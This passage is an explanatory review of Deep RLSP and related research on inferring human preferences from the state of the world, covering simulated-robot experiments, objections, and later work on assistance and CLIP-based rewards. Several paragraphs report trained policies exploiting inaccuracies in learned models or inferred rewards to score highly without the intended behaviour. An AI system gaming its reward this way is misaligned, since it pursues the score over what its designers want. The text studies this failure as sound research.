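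In the current version of the hopper, each time step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a horizon of 10 steps covers 0.08 seconds and even 30 steps cover only about a quarter of a second. That is long enough to show how the robot is moving, but not how it started moving that way. In the story about Alice, the past is much longer, and she had time to walk through the room and avoid the vase. Better models may extend the horizon. *SkyJEPA* (2026) describes a model of drone flight that predicts in an abstract learned representation and remains stable over long horizons, although it predicts forwards rather than backwards.

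Lindner and Shah also tried to replace the simulator with learned forward models. The resulting policies worked inside the learned models but failed in the real simulator. This is likely because a learned model is inaccurate in some places, and reinforcement learning tends to find any inaccuracy that increases the reward. If a model wrongly predicts that a certain kick will send the cheetah forward without tipping it over, the policy will learn to kick that way. The successful experiments therefore depended on an accurate simulator, and they do not show that Deep RLSP can work without one.

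The rewards inferred for the skills had a related weakness, in that policies trained on them for longer behaved worse. For the skills, the researchers therefore showed the policies that Deep RLSP had produced during its own training, whereas for the running tests they trained a policy on the final reward for longer before scoring it.

The probable explanation is that the inferred reward is reliable only near behaviour that the algorithm has already compared with the reconstructed past. If the policy starts to exploit the reward during training, the forward trajectories move away from the backward ones and the next update corrects the weights. This correction stops once the weights are fixed, so further training can find movements that score highly but look nothing like balancing. This is less of a problem for running, because a policy that takes a preference for speed to extremes just runs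 faster.

The balancing experiment therefore produced a fairly good policy, but not a reward function that another robot could safely maximise. The policy may be enough for imitation. Lacking such a reward function is still a serious limitation for the original purpose, because a household robot has to combine the inferred reward with Alice's instructions and plan new behaviour.

### How far the method scaled

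The number of possible states had confined RLSP to gridworlds. Deep RLSP overcame this obstacle. It used features it had learned itself to infer useful rewards for simulated robots whose positions and velocities vary continuously.

But the observed states came from trained simulated agents, so Deep RLSP did not infer any human preferences in the MuJoCo experiments. The expert policies also matched the algorithm's model of Alice unusually well, because Lindner and Shah trained them with soft actor-critic, the same method that Deep RLSP uses to predict how an agent with a given reward will behave. Someone living in a house will forget things, act out of habit and change their mind, and the experiments did not test how well the method works on such behavior.

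The "human" and the "robot" also had the same body and task, so Lindner and Shah could use the inferred policy directly as the robot's policy. A real robot would have to work out what Alice's behaviour implied for a different body, and often for a different job, since she does not necessarily want it to repeat what she did.

The MuJoCo tests also didn't cover avoiding side effects, the use for which the theory is most promising. Shah argues in the dissertation that the state of the world is particularly informative about what a robot should leave unchanged, but the pendulum, cheetah and hopper environments contain nothing like a vase for the robot to protect. Lindner and Shah used them to test whether Deep RLSP could continue an activity, and tested whether it could avoid side effects only in the gridworlds.

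## What did the authors leave to be done, and has anyone done it?

In 2021 Lindner and Shah named four problems for later work: training better models and features, learning from places that several people have shaped, applying the result to a robot that differs from those people, and learning safety constraints. Later research has dealt with parts of this. A 2023 model of human intuition removed RLSP's fixed horizon, though it works in small puzzles with known rules. Shah's dissertation explained how a robot could combine evidence from a room with questions to its owner. Lindner later derived rewards from written descriptions, which does not involve the past.

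### The 2021 list

Lindner and Shah doubted that their simple ways of training the features and inverse models would work in much bigger environments or on physical robots. They hoped to use advances in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions. Shah and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that a robot could build such a model while it works, and revise its beliefs about Alice's preferences as the model improves. But a robot learning this way might break a vase before it learns that vases break. Training the model on data from a simulator or from other homes would be safer.

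Having several people in a house could make one part of the problem easier. RLSP's inferred weights mix the task Alice was doing with the rules she kept while doing it. If she was walking to the black door, a robot that adds her weights to its own instructions gets some reward for going to the black door too. Shah and colleagues proposed separating the two:

inferred weights = task weights + frame weights

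final weights = frame weights + λ × specified weights

The frame weights cover conditions that should hold during any task, such as intact vases. One person's traces give little indication of which preferences belong to the frame and which to the task. But if we can tell from a house that Alice, Ben and Carla were each doing something different and none of them broke the vase, then keeping it intact is probably part of the frame, as is anything else they share, while whatever varies between them is probably part of the task.

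However, people who share a house also disagree, and RLSP assumes that only one person has been acting. If Alice keeps opening a window and Ben keeps closing it, an algorithm that treats them as one person may infer that neither cares much whether it is open, even though both do.

Lindner and Shah thought Deep RLSP was very promising for learning safety constraints. A constraint rules an action out, but the algorithm currently produces at most a negative weight, which only reduces the reward for that action, so the robot will still walk through the vase if its instructions give enough reward for arriving quickly.

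### What the state of the world leaves out

Shah had published a list of objections to RLSP in 2019. Some concern mistakes in the robot's model of the world. For example, a robot that does not know that dust settles by itself will attribute a dusty vase to Alice's actions and infer that she wants it dusty.

Without a model of cause and effect, a robot could still look for patterns and preserve them. Shah's example is that most cliffs have no warning signs, so such a robot might stop people from putting signs up. He was not too worried about this, because how the world works is a matter of fact and a powerful AI system should know it. He was less sure about features, because "broken vase" may be a natural way to divide up the world, or it may only seem natural to people because they care about vases.

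Another objection is that RLSP treats s₀, the state in which the robot arrives, as the end of Alice's activity, as if she had been working towards exactly that state. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes her living room full of boxes. Shah saw no good reason for this assumption. He and his coauthors had taken it from an existing IRL method, where it does less harm, and noticed the mistake only when they were nearly finished.

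Some preferences leave no trace because people can't influence the things they have preferences about. Nobody can move quasars, for example, so their positions reveal nothing about what people want. Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, even though they need it, because they did not put it there. It might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, since they have been adding it. The researchers consider this of limited relevance to household robots but possibly important for more capable systems.

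RLSP also assumes that preferences stay the same. Shah credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the objection that human values are underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation. A longer horizon gives the algorithm more evidence from the past, but some of it will concern things that Alice no longer wants. A nursery that she furnished ten years ago is weak evidence of how she would like to use the room now.

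In TalkRL's *Rohin Shah* (2022), an episode of a reinforcement learning podcast, the host, Robin Chauhan, recalled seeing the RLSP poster in 2018 and wondering whether a robot would copy the world's flaws, such as hunger and traffic accidents. Shah replied that this is often not a problem if the robot can see the whole world. It would notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food to people, and infer that people care about food. Because people do not put as much effort into supplying food as they could, the robot would also infer that they care about other things.

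Shah then acknowledged that, because the algorithm assumes people are roughly rational, it might conclude that Western countries care a lot about feeding their own citizens and only a little about feeding anyone else. He thought this was maybe not what one would want a robot to learn, but that in some sense it accurately described those countries' priorities, judging by their actions.

That reply treats a country as a single agent whose actions reveal its wishes. Hunger can also persist because the people who care most have little money or power, or because governments fail to cooperate. RLSP cannot represent either explanation, so it would infer a lack of concern in both cases.

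### Would watching people work better?

A commenter on Shah's 2019 post asked how RLSP compares with large-scale IRL, in which many people would wear recording devices for months or years and an algorithm would learn from everything they did. Shah guessed that large-scale IRL would significantly outperform RLSP because it would have far more data, even if RLSP could look further into the past. He also thought RLSP was much more fragile, because slight errors in the dynamics, features or list of possible actions would cause large errors in the inferred reward.

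He thought RLSP's reward might be safer to maximise than one that captures more of what people care about but has exploitable gaps, because RLSP's reward tends to favour keeping things as they are. He still expected large-scale IRL to do better overall, but said both would be bad.

These were guesses, and the comparison leaves out that recording people for a year is expensive and intrusive, whereas a robot sees the room it works in anyway. The two methods can also work together. A robot could use recordings from a few volunteers to learn how people in general behave, and then use the state of Alice's house to learn about her.

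Shah suggested a similar combination with *inverse reward design*, a method that treats a stated reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted, given the training environment the designer had in mind. The method produces a range of plausible rewards, which RLSP could use as its starting point. He noted that this would be hard to test, because the existing test environments for inverse reward design don't include anyone who has already been arranging things to suit themselves. The gridworlds used to test relative reachability have the same drawback.

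In the same discussion, Shah said he was not attached to simulating the past and that it was probably not the best way to extract preferences from the state of the world. He cared about the idea that the state contains information about those preferences.

### A model of how people read a snapshot

In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) also simulated the past, but they wanted to explain how people can guess from a single picture what someone in it is trying to do. Their work builds on RLSP and on separate cognitive science research on how people, including children, draw conclusions from physical traces.

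For a snapshot x and each possible goal g, they apply Bayes' rule:

p(g | x) ∝ p(x | g) × p(g)

To find p(x | g), they average over all the journeys that a person with goal g might make, from any starting point. They weight each journey by its probability under the same Boltzmann-rational model of behaviour that RLSP uses. A journey counts for 0 if it misses x and for 1 divided by its length if it passes through x, because the observer could have looked at any moment along the way. For example, a journey of 5 states through x counts for 1/5, and one of 20 states for 1/20.

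In principle, this handles the case of the moving boxes, because the snapshot can come from the middle of an activity. It also removes the horizon T, to which RLSP is sensitive, because the average includes trajectories of every length.

Chandra and colleagues estimate this average by starting at x and working backwards, as Deep RLSP does. A more obvious method is to simulate journeys from possible starting points and discard the ones that don't reach x. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger did this earlier, and their model's predictions were close to human judgements, but it needed more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal in a 7-by-7 grid. Chandra and colleagues took their techniques from computer graphics, where a program draws a scene by following rays of light backwards from the camera until they reach a lamp. Most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera, so following them forwards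 would waste most of the computation.

Deep RLSP trains neural networks to predict what happened before the observed state. Chandra and colleagues instead choose earlier states with a simple rule that favours plausible ones, then correct for the rule's bias. If the rule picks a step three times as often as the model of behaviour implies, paths with that step get a third of the weight.

At each step back in time, the algorithm ends the path with a fixed probability, say 0.1. A path ends at the first opportunity with probability 0.1, so the algorithm multiplies its contribution by 10. It ends at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the multiplier is about 11.1. Long paths are rare in the sample, but their larger multipliers give them the correct weight in the average.

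Some backward paths might never reach a plausible starting point, for example if the observer knows that someone set out from a red house somewhere in a large city. So the algorithm also simulates some journeys forwards from likely starting points and stores them. When a backward path meets a stored one, the algorithm joins the two.

With these changes, 10 samples per goal gave results of comparable quality to the earlier 300,000. The resulting figure of 30,000 times greater efficiency counts samples, not computing time. The researchers tested the method on three kinds of puzzle:

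- In a simple grid, an agent is walking towards one of three gems.
- In a larger grid, locked doors block the way to the gems, and the agent first has to fetch the right key.
- In the block puzzle, someone has been spelling a word with six lettered blocks, but a fire alarm interrupts them and they leave the room. The algorithm has to infer the word and which blocks they touched.

The block puzzle is the closest to Alice's room, since the person has gone and only the arrangement is left.

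The table shows the distance between each method's probabilities at 10 samples and those that Chandra and colleagues' method produces with 1,000 samples. A distance of 0 means the two sets of probabilities are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

| Puzzle | Forward simulation | Chandra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simple grid, two possible entrances | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Simple grid, start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
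| Keys and doors, no key in hand | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

This comparison favours the new method because it uses that method's own answers as the standard. When the researchers used 10,000 forward simulations as the standard instead, the new method was still closer in the key puzzle (0.410 against 0.672), but by a smaller ratio. In the block puzzle, forward simulation sometimes produced no usable samples in 1,000 attempts.

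Chandra and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge snapshots from the puzzles, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with their answers. This is good evidence that the model matches human intuition, which was the aim of the study, but weaker evidence that its inferences are correct, because people can share a mistaken impression of what someone was doing.

Unlike Deep RLSP, the method takes account of where the person is likely to have started and gives a probability for every goal instead of a single best answer. But it has to check the goals one at a time, which is practical for three gems and impossible for every combination of reward weights. It also assumes that the person wants to reach one particular state. As it stands, it would not learn prohibitions such as not breaking a vase on the way there, the kind of preference Shah considered the state of the world most informative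 about.

### What Shah and Lindner did next

A range of probabilities is useful to a robot that can ask questions. Shah's dissertation embeds learning from the state of the world in a model called *assistance*, in which the robot has to maximise a reward function that only the human knows. The robot therefore learns as part of its task, examining the room or asking about it when it expects the answer to improve what it does next.

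In the TalkRL interview, Shah gave the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so it makes the crust and asks about the filling when she comes home. A system that first settles on a reward function and then maximises it could not make this plan, because the question comes halfway through the work.

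The two vases from the invented example at the start show how the state of a room could fit in. The robot gave a probability of 0.64 that Alice values the vase on her route and 0.34 that she values the one in the far corner. Suppose each vase now stands in the robot's way. The robot loses 1 point for a detour, 0.5 for asking a question, and 10 for breaking a vase that Alice values. It loses nothing for breaking one she doesn't value.

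| Plan | Expected cost, vase on her route | Expected cost, vase in far corner |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight through | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Take the detour | 1 | 1 |
| Ask, then detour only if she values it | 0.5 + 0.64 = 1.14 | 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84 |

The robot should walk around the first vase without bothering Alice and ask her about the second. This would also solve the gridworld in which RLSP breaks the far-away vase. But the calculation requires probabilities, and Deep RLSP produces only one set of weights. Shah also said in the interview that his argument for assistance is about mathematically optimal agents and doesn't address how to build one.

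Shah joined DeepMind's technical AGI safety team after his doctorate, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation*. When ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, last checked the public code for Deep RLSP in May 2025, the code had not changed since 4 May 2021.

Shah then worked on BASALT, a benchmark for algorithms that learn from human feedback. Its tasks, such as building a waterfall in Minecraft and taking a scenic picture of it, are hard to express as a reward function. Designers can train their agents with demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or anything else, and human judges decide which of two agents did better. People give this feedback deliberately, so BASALT does not continue RLSP's idea of learning from the state in which people have left the world.

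In his newsletter, Shah argued that MuJoCo tasks often have only a few reasonable goals, which makes them a poor test for an algorithm that is supposed to work out the goal. A cheetah can run forwards or backwards but has few other recognisable goals, while Minecraft players could have a great many. This affects how much the Deep RLSP experiments can show.

The same newsletter issue summarises research by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues on imitation methods in the same family as GAIL. They found that the best settings for learning from people differ from those for learning from trained agents. People sometimes stop and think, for instance, so their next action does not depend only on the current state. When Deep RLSP samples the past, it assumes that actions depend only on the current state, and the expert policies in its MuJoCo tests met that assumption by design.

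Lindner's later research offers a different answer to the problem of features. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, describe training a simulated humanoid from one-sentence descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP, a model trained on a large number of images and their captions, which turns both pictures and text into lists of numbers. The reward at each moment is the similarity between the numbers for the current image and those for the description:

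r(s) = cos(CLIP(image of s), CLIP(description))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The researchers could also supply a neutral description, such as "a humanoid", and reduce the influence of anything in the image that does not help distinguish the goal from that description.

Unlike Deep RLSP's autoencoder, which learned its features from random movement, CLIP learned from pictures that people had described, so many of its features already correspond to human concepts. The humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. It could not stand competently on one leg or cross its arms, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the limits of the CLIP models they used. It learned to kneel only with the largest of those models.

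They also found little sign that the humanoid was exploiting flaws in the reward. Some such behaviour appeared in early experiments with smaller CLIP models but disappeared with bigger ones. The rewards Deep RLSP inferred for skills had held up less well under longer training. People judged the humanoid's success because its tasks had no true reward.

CLIP relies on learned associations between images and words. It does not reconstruct a past or infer what a particular person wants. Someone still has to write the description, and if Alice asks for a robot kneeling by the purple door, she has not mentioned the vase.
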